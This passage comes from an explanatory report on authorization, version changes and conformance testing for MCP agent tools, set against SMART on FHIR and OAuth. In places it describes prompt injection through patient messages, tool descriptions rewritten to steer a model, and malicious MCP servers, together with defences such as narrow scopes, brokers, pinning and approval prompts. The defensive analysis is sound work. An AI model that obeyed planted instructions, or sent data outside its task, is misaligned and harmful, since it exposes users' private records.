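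If an agent later needs more, it goes through what MCP calls step-up authorization. Suppose the calendar agent can read events and the user asks it to move a meeting:

1. The agent calls the tool that edits events.
2. The server refuses with HTTP status 403 and names the missing scope. It should name all the scopes the call needs at once, so that the user doesn't face several requests in a row.
3. The client combines the new scope with those it requested earlier and sends the user back to the consent page.
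4. If the user agrees, the client receives a new token and repeats the call. It should give up after a few failed attempts.

Health developers discussed a similar idea years earlier. Health Intersections' *#FHIR DevDays* (2019) records a proposal that the response to a refused request should include the scope that would allow it, so that apps could start with little access and ask for more.

The client combines the old and new scopes because a token with only the new one might not let the agent read the calendar. But step-up authorization only adds permissions, so after the agent moves one meeting, its token can still edit events until it expires, and a refresh token may extend that access. A client could avoid this by using a separate short-lived token for the edit and then returning to the original.

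Client support for step-up consent seems uneven. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported in February 2026 that the only way to grant a missing scope was to log out and start again. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer found that OpenAI's instructions for app makers differed from MCP's. These are individual reports, and later versions may have fixed both problems. Where step-up doesn't work, developers have a strong reason to request every scope at the start.

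### Fixed scopes, structured requests and checks on each call

A scope can separate reading from writing, but it usually doesn't specify the purpose of a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The limit is $1,500, and the agent finds a ticket for $847.

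A fixed scope might permit payments in general. RFC 9396, the standard for Rich Authorization Requests, instead lets the client send structured details such as an amount and a recipient, which the user can approve and the server can enforce. A policy check adds another control by examining each call just before it runs.

| | Fixed scope | Structured request | Policy check on each call |
|---|---|---|---|
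| Flight example | The agent may make payments | The agent may pay an airline up to $1,500 for this trip | This $847 payment may proceed because the agent has made no other for the trip |
| Time of decision | When the user connects the agent | When the user approves the details | When the agent makes the call |
| What it requires | A server that enforces the scope | Field names that both sides understand | A program outside the model that sees every call |
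| Main weakness | It ignores amount and purpose | Someone has to turn the user's request into exact fields | Poor rules block useful work or allow harmful calls |

Structured requests work best when an industry already agrees on its terms. Payments have amounts and recipients, and health records have patients and categories. A request such as "sort out my inbox" is much harder to convert into fields, and if the agent's own model does the conversion, it might ask for more than the user meant. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find that OAuth has no standard way to match scopes to an agent's abilities. They cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, which makes it hard to give each agent different limits.

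Policy checks can take earlier calls into account. Three payments of $600 would each be within the $1,500 limit but would total $1,800, so the checker needs to track what the agent has already spent.

The checker's location also matters. Surapani and colleagues explain that a checker close to the model has access to the user's task, but an agent may be able to reach tools by a route that bypasses it. A checker at the service that holds the data is harder to avoid but often receives only a token and a request. They recommend using several checkers, although each adds some delay and another set of rules to maintain.

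The review covers 89 sources. Two of its authors rated ten kinds of control against seven requirements that their own team had proposed, so the ratings are informed judgements about published designs. No control scored above "partial" for limiting what an agent can learn by combining information from several permitted calls.

For a typical MCP system within one organisation, the review rates checks during use as "substantial", because the server validates the token and scope on every request. Elsewhere it says MCP's authorization rules don't address such checks. The two statements probably refer to different checks. MCP requires a token check on each call, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the call fits the user's task.

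### When a permitted call brings new powers

Some tool calls give the agent something it can use later, such as a password, a cloud computer or another agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to spend $20 on one isolated computer that can only read data. The price, payment and delivery can all be correct, yet the computer may come with an administrator's credentials. A check on the purchase would miss this because the transaction record looks the same either way.

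Zhu and Wang propose that a separate program, the broker, keep the new resource in quarantine. The broker asks the provider what the resource can do and gives the agent access only if that fits the task's limits. It also checks each later use. The agent never receives the raw credentials. The broker counts what the agent already has, so an agent with permission for one worker can't use four accounts to collect four free workers. A refund doesn't restore the agent's allowance while the purchased credential still works.

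In the main test, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another, which connected MCP to the container software Docker, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised container. These tests show that the program follows its rules in the cases chosen for testing. The formal guarantees assume that every new resource passes through the broker and that providers report accurately what each resource can do. If a provider described its permissions vaguely or incompletely, the broker could not approve anything safely.

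Cloud companies already offer part of this protection. Amazon Web Services, for example, requires separate permissions for starting a computer and for giving it a powerful role. An operator could use that separation now and quarantine only agents that acquire accounts or credentials on their own.

### If hidden instructions mislead the model

Suppose the clinic's agent also reads patients' messages, and one message contains text that leads the model to act against the clinician's wishes. Surapani and colleagues argue that the damage then depends on the authority the agent has at that moment. Limits that the model itself is supposed to apply may fail, while those that other software enforces can still work:

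| Control | Does it still help? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fixed scope | Yes, if the server checks each record | The agent misuses the access it has |
| Structured request | Yes, if the user approved it before the agent read the message | The agent misuses whatever the details permit |
| Step-up authorization | Only if the user refuses | The request looks like a normal part of the task |
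| User confirmation | Partly | The user approves out of habit |
| Policy check on each call | Yes, if it doesn't rely on the model's account of the task | Permitted calls cause harm in combination |
| Quarantine of new resources | Yes, if every resource passes through it | The agent misuses resources it already has |

A misled agent could expose at most 40 of the clinic's records with the laboratory scope, but 800,000 with `user/*.rs`. Narrow scopes are therefore valuable even though they can't detect the attack. They would also reduce the loss if a thief stole the token, as in the vendor breaches.

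A narrow scope would not stop the agent from emailing those 40 results to a stranger if it also had permission to send email, because reading the results and sending a message are each allowed. Surapani and colleagues describe systems that track where information came from and block certain combinations of actions. One of them, CaMeL, takes its plan only from the user's request, so text that the agent reads later can't change which steps it follows. Such systems are somewhat less flexible, because an agent sometimes has a good reason to change its plan after reading a message.

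A simpler rule is to require fresh approval for any change or outgoing message once the agent has read text from an outsider. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the approval prompt show the recipient, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and that users be able to edit the call or approve it once. They would reserve these prompts for serious actions such as payments, deletions and external messages, because frequent requests encourage users to approve automatically. If the clinic's agent only has to summarise results for the clinician, it can do that without an email tool, and the clinic may not need a prompt at all.

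## Changing versions and retiring old ones

Many of the controls described so far first appeared in a later version of a standard. HL7 added filtered scopes in the second version of SMART on FHIR, and MCP added the issuer check in its fifth. A new rule protects nobody until clients and servers adopt it, and frequent changes leave more servers on old versions. But if the rules change slowly, everyone keeps using designs with known weaknesses.

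Old servers can lag far behind the rules. MCP has required PKCE since March 2025, but most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2026 did not properly enforce it. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

### What FHIR promises not to break

HL7 gives each part of FHIR a maturity level from 0, for a draft, to 5. Level 2 requires at least three independently built systems to have successfully exchanged data at a test event. Level 5 requires two published releases and at least five independent systems in real use in more than one country. "Normative" content ranks above level 5. Later releases may add optional elements to it but, except in rare cases, may not change it in ways that break working software.

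Release 4, which HL7 published at the end of 2018, was the first with normative content. This included the basic web interface and the patient and observation resources, but most other clinical resources could still change. The developer of the cholesterol app can therefore expect observations to keep their form, while an app that reads medication orders may need changes for a later release.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no comparable maturity levels for its core features. In March 2025 it added support for sending several messages in one batch, then removed it 84 days later. Developers would have known not to depend on batching if it had carried a low maturity level. MCP's lifecycle policy mentions this case but leaves an experimental tier to a later proposal.

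In the United States, the timing of version changes also depends on regulation. Most hospitals use record systems certified under a Department of Health and Human Services programme, and the programme's rules specify exact versions of standards. The 2020 rules specified FHIR Release 4 and version 1.0.0 of SMART on FHIR. HL7 published FHIR Release 5 in 2023, but the department kept Release 4 when it next updated the rules, in January 2024.

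App developers can write for one version and reach thousands of hospitals. The disadvantage is delay. HL7 finished version 2 of SMART on FHIR, with its narrower scopes, in late 2021, but the 2024 update accepted version 1 for certification until 1 January 2026. For about four years, then, a system could be certified with only the broad scopes.

Through the Standards Version Advancement Process, the department approves newer versions of the standards in its rules, and a vendor can adopt one before the deadline if it notifies its customers. Other vendors can stay on the old version, so an app has to support both. The department can also change which features it certifies. In December 2025 it proposed removing more than half of its certification criteria.

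### How OAuth withdrew the implicit flow

No regulator sets a deadline for OAuth as a whole, and its implicit flow took much longer to retire. In this flow, the authorization server puts the access token in the web address that returns the user to the app. The 2012 standard included it for apps that run entirely in a browser, because browsers then made it hard for such apps to exchange a code for a token. But putting the token in the address exposes it to the same leaks that PKCE guards against for authorization codes. The app also can't reliably tell whether the authorization server issued the token to it or to a different app.

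The 2012 OAuth standard advised developers to weigh the implicit flow's convenience against its risks, and an IETF threat analysis described the leaks in January 2013. A safer method, PKCE, has been available since 2015. In November 2018 the OAuth working group's draft security guidance advised clients to stop using the implicit flow, and that guidance became final in January 2025 as RFC 9700. The final version still says only that clients "SHOULD NOT" use the flow unless they prevent the known attacks, but it forbids the flow in which users give an app their password.

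OAuth 2.1, which merges the original standard with later security advice, leaves out both flows. The working group adopted it in 2020, and it was still a draft in November 2025, when MCP's fourth version required authorization servers to implement it. MCP has relied on OAuth 2.1 since it first added OAuth, so it never had an implicit flow to retire. Services with older apps have to decide when to turn the flow off, which breaks any app that hasn't been updated.

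### Five versions of MCP in 21 months

MCP names each version after its date:

| Version | Days since the previous one | Main changes in authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | – | No standard login for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | OAuth, with DCR recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | MCP servers separated from authorization servers; clients must name the server a token is for |
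| 25 November 2025 | 160 | CIMD recommended; clients can request more scopes during a task; OpenID Connect discovery accepted |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Issuer check; client credentials tied to one authorization server; DCR deprecated |

A developer who finished an MCP server in April 2025 would have had three new versions to deal with by August 2026. Some changes required little work from that developer. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, for example, requires clients to check the issuer, which they can do even when connected to an old MCP server. Other changes, such as separating the MCP server from the authorization server, could require a redesign.

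A server's version date is a poor guide to its security, because even the July 2026 version leaves authorization optional. Operators should check what an old server enforces, including whether it rejects tokens intended for other services, before deciding how urgently to upgrade it.

Releases should now be easier to plan for. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules them for the last Tuesday of March and September, starting on 30 March 2027. Proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, and late ones wait for the next release. In the last month, only critical security fixes and fixes for defects that would block the release can go in.

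The next release was originally due in December 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol roadmap. The roadmap also gives priority to DPoP, which ties tokens to their holders, and to token exchange for agents that act on a user's behalf, so one drawback of the extra months is that these features could arrive later.

### Why MCP dropped sessions

The July 2026 version broke with earlier ones mainly by removing sessions. Previously, a client opened a connection with a handshake, in which the two sides agreed on a version and described their capabilities. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. A company running its server on several machines had to keep sending each client to the same machine or have all the machines share a session store.

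Each request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any of the company's machines can answer it. If a server needs to keep information between calls, it issues a handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) proposed these handles as a replacement for sessions.

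Kurtis Van Gent, a core maintainer from Google, argues that work can continue when a machine or a whole region fails. He also says, as the Agentic AI Foundation reports, that engineers can debug a self-contained request without reconstructing what came before it. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) release-candidate post, a visible handle is more useful than a hidden session because the model can pass it from one tool to another. The change makes requests larger, but Wagner (2026) reports in *MCP Went Stateless* that MCP co-creator David Soria Parra considers the extra data small for most uses.

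Those are good reasons for the design, but they don't settle how much notice developers should have had. The same release introduced a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, but sessions and the handshake never went through that process. The twelve-month window covers only features that remain in the new version, although SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* told companies that they had 12 months to get ready. For sessions, developers had ten weeks' notice between the release candidate and the final version, plus any warning they took from earlier plans.

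In practice the change was less disruptive, because software can support several versions at once. Wagner reports that Cloudflare, GitHub and Google Cloud do this on their MCP servers. A new client that connects to an old server should fall back to the old protocol, and Pamela Fox of Microsoft recommends that servers support both if they can. This keeps old servers reachable, but each developer then has to maintain and test two sets of code.

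The maintainers say they needed "a clean break" and don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. They expect developers who adopt the July 2026 version to be able to follow later ones without rewriting how their software connects. Their roadmap may soon test this expectation, since it includes a redesign of how tools return results and a new way for clients to talk to local servers.

### How a feature leaves MCP

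Under the lifecycle policy, every feature of the core protocol is active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature still works, but new software should not adopt it. Deprecation requires a formal proposal that gives the reason and names any replacement. The core maintainers may later remove the feature without another proposal, although the release-candidate post said they would need one. They can also leave it deprecated indefinitely.

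The twelve months run from the release of the first version that marks the feature as deprecated. For DCR, the calculation is:

1. The July 2026 version deprecated DCR on 28 July 2026.
2. Twelve months later is 28 July 2027. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows removal in the first version released on or after that date.
3. The release planned for 30 March 2027 is too early. The next is due on 28 September 2027.

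The earliest planned date is therefore 28 September 2027, 14 months after deprecation and 22 months after MCP began to recommend CIMD instead.

The new schedule will usually make the wait longer, because the last Tuesday of a month generally falls a day or two earlier than it did the year before. A feature that the maintainers deprecate on 30 March 2027 will not be eligible for removal on 28 March 2028, because that is two days short of twelve months. Removal would have to wait until September 2028, about 18 months after deprecation, unless the maintainers moved a release date.

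Maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days if a feature presents an active security risk. There must be a published advisory or evidence of real attacks, and no way to fix the problem while keeping the feature. DCR probably doesn't qualify. Zhou and colleagues' findings led to published vulnerabilities in open registration, but an authorization server can restrict who registers and which redirect addresses it accepts. If it did qualify, the March 2027 release could drop it, since DCR's 90 days ended on 26 October 2026.

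The periods of notice compare as follows:

| Old method | Safer replacement available | Formal notice to stop | End date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART on FHIR version 1, in US certification | Late 2021 | January 2024 | 1 January 2026 | About 24 months |
| OAuth implicit flow | 2015 | Draft advice in November 2018, final in January 2025 | None | Over six years from draft to final advice |
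| DCR in MCP | November 2025 | July 2026 | 28 September 2027 at the earliest | At least 14 months |

These end dates have different effects. The US deadline applies to vendors that want to keep their certification. If MCP removes DCR, the change affects only the newest version, so old servers can keep offering it. MCP's notice period of fourteen months is the shortest of the three, but it seems reasonable for DCR because CIMD already works and DCR's weaknesses are well documented.

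Developers may not notice a deprecation. The project's official software libraries must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn when a program uses one. But a library might support only the latest version, a problem the policy lists among its open questions. A developer who rarely updates the library could then move from a release that predates the warning to one that no longer has the feature. Developers who don't use an official library get no automatic warning.

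Official pages are also inconsistent about when the older HTTP+SSE transport, which MCP first deprecated in March 2025, can be removed. The transport has "a year-long offramp" according to the Model Context Protocol release post, but under the list of deprecated features it can be removed three months after the lifecycle policy became final. Operators who still use it should plan for the shorter period.

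Maintainers can deprecate a feature because few people use it, but the project has no shared usage data and relies on reports from library maintainers. Operators, however, can count how many clients of their own servers still use an old protocol version before turning it off, because every request under the July 2026 rules carries a version.

### Who has to protect the state now

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, which sells protection for web services, argue that the July 2026 version moves important duties from the protocol to developers. They credit it with ending the theft of session IDs, stopping servers from prompting users at arbitrary times, and ending weak login methods such as the implicit flow, though MCP's OAuth rules had excluded that flow since March 2025.

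Their main concern is information that passes through the client. Suppose the calendar agent asks a server to delete three meetings. The server replies that it needs confirmation and attaches a record of what it was doing. The client asks the user and repeats the call with the answer and the record. If the server doesn't check the returned record, someone could alter it or send back another user's record instead.

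A server can prevent this by adding a code to the record,

*t* = HMAC(*k*, user, expiry, state)

where *k* is a key that only the server's machines hold. When the record returns, the server computes *t* again from the user in the access token and rejects the record if the codes differ. The specification tells developers to verify the record but, as Zavodchik and colleagues point out, prescribes no method. The code also doesn't stop a client from returning the same valid record twice. A server that makes payments would need to remember which records it has already used, which brings back some of the shared storage that the new design was meant to avoid.

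Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, similarly warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a handle is a string in the conversation and that anyone who can read or insert it can use it. This is true only if the server treats the handle as proof of identity. A server that checks that the handle's owner matches the user in the access token will refuse a stranger. A server without a login has no user to check against, so its handles must be impossible to guess and should not lead to anything private.

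Checking the owner doesn't fully answer Kale's point, because hidden instructions could lead a user's own agent to use one of that user's handles for the wrong purpose. The limits on tool calls described earlier are still needed to guard against this.

Some of the other risks that Zavodchik and colleagues list come from new features:

| Feature | Risk | Check the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
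| Extra information attached to each request | A client claims to be an administrator or another customer | Take identity only from the validated token |
| Tool arguments copied into headers | Passwords or personal data reach logs and gateways | Keep sensitive arguments out of headers |
| Interactive panels inside the assistant | Stored web code runs when another user opens the panel | Clean stored content before displaying it |
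| Long-running tasks | A client starts costly work and disconnects | Limit the tasks each user can start |

Den Delimarsky, a lead maintainer, accepts part of the criticism. According to Wagner, he says developers are now responsible for creating and managing state. But the old protocol enforced less than its critics sometimes imply. MCP's security guidance already told developers not to treat a session ID as a login, and the server still had to check who was calling. The July 2026 version makes that duty more visible. It probably increases the risk for developers who relied on a library to manage sessions and now have to write that code themselves.

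Mistakes are also likely in the new code, at least at first. Official libraries could reduce them by protecting returned records unless a developer deliberately turns the protection off.

### When a tool changes after approval

A tool can change without any change to the protocol. Suppose a user approves a tool described as listing calendar events. A month later, the server's operator rewrites the description, which the model reads as guidance on how to behave. The new text could correct a mistake or steer the model towards a different tool. The server still uses the same version of MCP, the token is still valid with the same scopes, and no OAuth check covers the description.

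MCP lets a server notify clients that its list of tools has changed, but the notice only prompts them to fetch the new list. The July 2026 version also lets clients cache the list for a period the server suggests, which delays both good and bad changes. Neither feature includes a check that the user still approves of the tools.

One protection is pinning, in which the client stores a hash of a tool's name, description and argument schema when the user approves it. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hash and withholds the tool if the hash has changed. The July 2026 rules make this easier because the list no longer varies between connections. Clients should still hash each tool separately, so that adding one tool doesn't invalidate approval of the others.

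| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Any change to the approved description or schema | New behaviour behind the same description | Someone must review honest updates |
| Signing | Changes by anyone without the publisher's key | Harmful changes that the publisher signs | Clients need to know whose key to trust |
| Renewed consent | Use of a changed tool before the user agrees | Changes that the user approves out of habit | Frequent interruptions |

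Bhatt, Narajala and Habler combined all three methods in a 2025 proposal called ETDI (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface). The tool's provider signs a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, which can be OAuth scopes. The client verifies the signature and stores the version the user approved. Any change to the definition requires a new version and signature, and the client then asks the user to approve the tool again. ETDI can also check each call against a policy to decide whether to allow it in the circumstances.

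ETDI would make it hard for an impostor to alter a genuine provider's tool. It would protect less against postmark-mcp, the false email server, because the server's author controlled the package and could have signed the harmful update as easily as the earlier versions. The code could also start copying emails without any change to the tool's description. For a local server, the user can pin the whole package to a version that someone has reviewed. A client can't inspect a remote server's code, so limits on what the server can reach are still necessary.

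Asking users to renew consent after every change could also produce far more prompts than they can consider. Suppose an employee's assistant is connected to 10 servers with 20 tools each, and each tool's description changes four times a year. The employee would get 800 consent requests a year. If 1,000 employees at a company used the same tools, they would have to make 800,000 decisions about the same 800 changes.

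The company could instead have an administrator review each change once and keep the old definition pinned until the review is done. If the server no longer accepts calls that follow the old definition, the tool stops working in the meantime. That interruption is probably acceptable for a tool that sends money or deletes records. For a tool that searches public documentation, the company could accept new descriptions automatically, as long as the agent using it has no access to more dangerous tools.

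## Testing implementations and vetting listed servers

An administrator who reviews a changed tool sees its description but not how its server behaves. Other people's checks can help if the administrator knows what each one covered. A conformance test checks whether a program's messages meet the standard. A security test sends requests an honest client would never make and records whether the program refuses them. Vetting examines the program's maker, including who they are and what they do with the data they receive.

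Protocol compliance, security and an honest owner are separate properties, and a server can have one but lack another. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested could complete an OAuth connection with an ordinary client, and every one had a security flaw. The developer of postmark-mcp could have followed every MCP rule and kept out every outside attacker while still copying users' emails, because no protocol rule covers what a server's owner does with the data. An honest company can also ship a server that exposes one customer's data to another, as Asana did.

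Conformance testing and security testing overlap when a standard contains security rules. A conformance suite can then include negative tests, which send invalid input, such as an expired token, and pass if the implementation rejects it.

### What certification missed in 2014

In 2014 the second stage of Meaningful Use, a US programme that paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records, required certified systems to exchange patient summaries in C-CDA (Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture), an HL7 format that predates FHIR. *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues, 2014) examined how well these documents would work in practice.

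Researchers contacted 107 health technology organisations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 products, some of them from vendors of certified record systems. They ran the documents through a validator used in certification, a data extraction program and an automated scoring tool. They also read the documents themselves and asked vendors how they had interpreted the rules.

D'Amore and colleagues recorded 615 observations of errors or of differences in how products expressed data, an average of about 29 per product, and identified 11 areas that hindered exchange. The total includes variation that the standard allowed, so it isn't a count of errors alone. Permitted variation can still do harm. If one system writes a dose as a number with a unit and another writes it as a sentence, both documents may be valid, but a program that looks for the number will miss the second dose.

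The sample was small and came from vendors willing to take part, who were probably more interested in exchange than the rest. Results across the industry may therefore have been worse.

Doctors still report similar trouble. In a later national survey, *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, fewer than a third said they often received outside information automatically across the types of data. Even those who routinely received it frequently found it hard to locate or use. Certification explains only part of this, because a doctor's experience also depends on the systems of every other organisation that treats the patient.

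### Inferno and OpenID certification

Later schemes test running software. Inferno, an open-source tool sponsored by the US health department's technology office, acts as a patient's app. It connects to a record system, goes through the SMART on FHIR consent steps, requests records and compares the replies with the standard.

In some tests, Inferno sends the wrong audience, an invalid authorization code or the wrong PKCE secret, and the record system must refuse the request. In another, the user approves only some of the scopes, and the system must withhold the types of record the user didn't approve.

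Vendors can run Inferno themselves during development. For certification, an accredited laboratory oversees the tests and a separate body grants the certificate. The government publishes a list of certified products. A vendor that fails can fix its software and try again, but without a certificate it would struggle to sell to hospitals, which can lose part of their Medicare payments if they use uncertified systems. The 2020 rules also required vendors to test their products in real clinical settings every year and publish the results, which partly closes the gap that the C-CDA study found.

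The certificate covers only the record vendor's product. Aggregators and app makers don't need one, and the flaws Alissa Knight found in 2021 were in their systems.

OpenID certification, which began in 2015, relies on implementers to test their own software. They run the OpenID Foundation's test suite, pay a fee and submit the logs with a signed declaration that the software conforms. The Foundation publishes the results. Many of the tests check that software rejects invalid input. For example, software that accepts logins must reject identity tokens with a bad signature, the wrong issuer or the wrong audience. Failing has little consequence, since an implementer can fix the software and run the suite again before submitting anything. Certification is voluntary unless a customer or regulator asks for it.

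An OpenID community group has also organised a test for MCP products, separate from OpenID certification. Results are due at a conference on 7–9 December 2026. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026), participants test one another's clients, servers and authorization servers on CIMD, OAuth access and enterprise-managed authorization, then report which features worked.

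The event should reveal combinations that don't work together, but the published summary can hide them. A participant needs only one tick to succeed, and a feature gets a tick if it worked with any partner, even if it failed with another. In the OpenID Foundation's invented example, an authorization server gets a tick for a login method that failed with one client. A blank can mean either that a feature failed or that nobody could test it. A company choosing a product should therefore read the individual reports, which the Foundation plans to publish afterwards. Almost all the test steps are ones that an honest client and server would take, so a tick is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

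### MCP's conformance suite

MCP has official software development kits (SDKs) in ten programming languages. Developers build most clients and servers on SDKs like these, so if two SDKs interpret a rule differently, products built on them may not work together. Paul Carleton of Anthropic, an MCP core maintainer, leads the work on a shared test suite. Carleton (2026) said in April that the suite covers OAuth flows and client ID metadata documents and simulates some attacks.

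The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes a suite that tests a client by starting a test server, running the client against it and checking the messages they exchange. To test a server, the suite connects as a client and sends requests. A library's maintainers can list known failures so that these don't stop their automated builds. The build still fails if a new failure appears, or if a listed one has been fixed but not removed from the list. A successful build therefore doesn't mean that the library passed every test.

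The Model Context Protocol project now requires a matching test before a standards proposal can become final, if the proposal changes behaviour another program could detect. Previously, tests were written after a new rule, if at all, and sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant libraries behaved differently. The proposal's sponsor must ensure that someone writes the test, and a working example of the feature must pass it. A separate file lists every mandatory or recommended requirement, with the check that covers it or the reason there is none. If a test contradicts the standard, the standard prevails. According to Carleton, the July 2026 version was the first released under the testing requirement.

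Test results also help to decide each library's tier, under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*:

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of required tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the new version's release | Within six months | No deadline |
| Fix for a critical bug | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No deadline |

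A bug is critical if it stops basic operations or is a vulnerability rated 7.0 or higher out of 10. In August 2026, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust in the first tier, Java and Ruby in the second, and Swift, PHP and Kotlin in the third. Ruby has since moved up to the first tier (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Maintainers run the tests on their own library and publish the results. To move up a tier, they submit their evidence to a working group, which decides. A Tier 1 library may drop a tier if any test fails continuously for four weeks. Developers can still use it, so the demotion mainly hurts its reputation.

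A pass rate means little without the number of tests behind it. The required set leaves out disputed tests and tests of experimental features and extensions. *Conformance evidence* (2026), published by the maker of one server library, reports 37 passes out of 37 scored scenarios. The full run had 50 scenarios, and nine of the 13 unscored ones failed, all for an extension that the library switches off. Excluding those nine seems fair, and the maker describes the record as evidence, "not certification". The reported results for mcpkit, an independent library, were 30 passes out of 30 on the server side and 0 out of 0 on the client side, so they include no client result.

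A single test run can also miss an intermittent fault. An earlier version of the library in *Conformance evidence* failed two of 80 checks during a full run because of a timing problem, though both affected scenarios passed when run alone. After fixing the problem, the library's developer ran the whole suite ten times in a row.

A company that builds its server on a Tier 1 library still writes its own tools, database queries and login settings. The library's score doesn't cover these, but the company can run the suite on the finished server. *Debugging the Hardest Parts of MCP with MCP Debugger* (Barbettini, 2026) describes a tool for this. Barbettini has repeatedly seen teams' local tests pass and problems begin when a real agent connects, especially where authorization is involved. Carleton's September talk was also due to introduce hosted tests for clients and servers already in use.

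### Which security rules the suite covers

The project's list of tested requirements, which mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage* reproduced in June 2026, covers 12 recent proposals. Added up, they contain 159 requirements. The suite had checks for 79, deliberately excluded 78 and had yet to cover two. Many exclusions are harmless, such as rules that a later proposal made unnecessary. Others concern security:

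| Security requirement | Covered in June 2026? |
|---|---|
| The client compares the issuer before it uses an authorization code | Yes |
| The client doesn't reuse one authorization server's credentials at another | Yes |
| The server refuses a request if a copied header value contradicts the body | Yes |
| The server rejects a returned record that someone has altered | Yes |
| The server ties a returned record to one user and an expiry time | No, classed as internal |
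| The client keeps refresh tokens confidential | No, classed as internal |
| The authorization server identifies itself in its reply | No, the suite can't yet run a login against it |
| The server publishes correct OAuth metadata and scopes | No, tests of server authorization don't exist yet |

The suite thus checks clients' use of OAuth much more closely than servers'. If the calendar server accepted tokens issued for the recipe server, it would break one of MCP's most important rules, but the June suite would probably not detect it. The requirement to write tests doesn't help, because it isn't retroactive and the ban on accepting other servers' tokens predates it. The testing requirement also exempts general hardening advice and, as the Model Context Protocol project acknowledges, calls for no security tests beyond a proposal's own requirements.

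In January 2026, Carleton proposed a set of server authorization tests on GitHub (pcarleton, 2026). The suite would supply an imitation authorization server, so that developers could test a server without setting up a real authorization server. Its 13 checks test whether the server refuses a request without a token, directs the client to an authorization server and accepts a request after login. None sends a forged token, an expired token or a token meant for another server. Tests that the server rejects these three kinds of token would be worth adding, and the imitation server could issue the tokens.

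Some rules classed as internal could also be tested from outside. A tester with two accounts could start an operation as one user, take the record the server returns, and send it back unaltered as the other user. If the server accepts it, the server has not tied the record to its user. The existing check wouldn't find this flaw because it only sends back altered records.

### What a directory listing means

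Users mostly find health apps and MCP servers through lists. The bodies that run such lists, or control access to data, check quite different things:

| Scheme | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Health app gallery | That the app works with a record system, and sometimes its privacy policy | How well the app protects data afterwards |
| CARIN code of conduct | The developer's own statement about its practices | Whether the statement is true and the software secure |
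| Google's security assessment | The app's security, tested by an independent laboratory | Faults that appear later, and misuse of data by the maker |
| MCP Registry | That the publisher controls the name it uses | The server's code and its owner's conduct |

Some app galleries are little more than catalogues, while Medicare reviews each app before it can use patients' real claims data. The CARIN Alliance, a group of insurers, health providers, technology companies and patient advocates, wrote its code of conduct for apps that patients choose themselves, which often fall outside US medical privacy law. Developers who sign up promise, among other things, to obtain consent before they share data. The code has some force because a regulator can treat a broken public promise as deception, but only after someone discovers the breach.

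Google's assessment examines the software most closely. It applies to apps that request the most sensitive permissions, such as reading all of a user's Gmail, and that handle the data on their own servers. The developer pays for a review at least once a year and loses access if the app doesn't pass. An annual review can still miss problems that arise between reviews, such as the malware infection at Context.ai. The cost is also hard to justify for a hobbyist whose server has 30 users.

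The official MCP Registry lists packages and servers hosted elsewhere. A publisher must show control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. The Registry leaves code scanning to the sites that host the packages and to other directories that reuse its entries. Its maintainers can remove a malicious entry once they learn of it.

It is worth checking who controls a server's name because so many servers come from unknown publishers. The browser company Island found that 92% of the MCP packages with an identifiable owner had no link to an organisation whose domain GitHub had verified. Island notes that even this link would only confirm control of a domain, and would not show that the package had passed a security review. Users also have to read names closely. The security company UpGuard points out that if a registry's names are case-sensitive, one person could own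 "HubSpot" and another "hubspot".

The weakest MCP marketplaces seem to check very little. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that it had submitted a malicious test server to 11 marketplaces and that nine had accepted it. According to its *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, they did so "with no review". OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the server a "trial balloon", and the file-storage company Box calls it a proof of concept.

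The test showed that an attacker could get a harmful server listed on most of those marketplaces. It did not measure how many people would have installed the server, how soon someone would have removed it, or how many of the servers already listed are malicious. OX Security, which sells protection against such attacks, did not name the marketplaces or describe the package's behaviour in its announcement, so outsiders can't judge whether a routine scan should have caught it or whether any of the nine marketplaces that listed it are widely used. The two marketplaces that didn't list the server may have reviewed it properly or may have rejected it for an unrelated reason.

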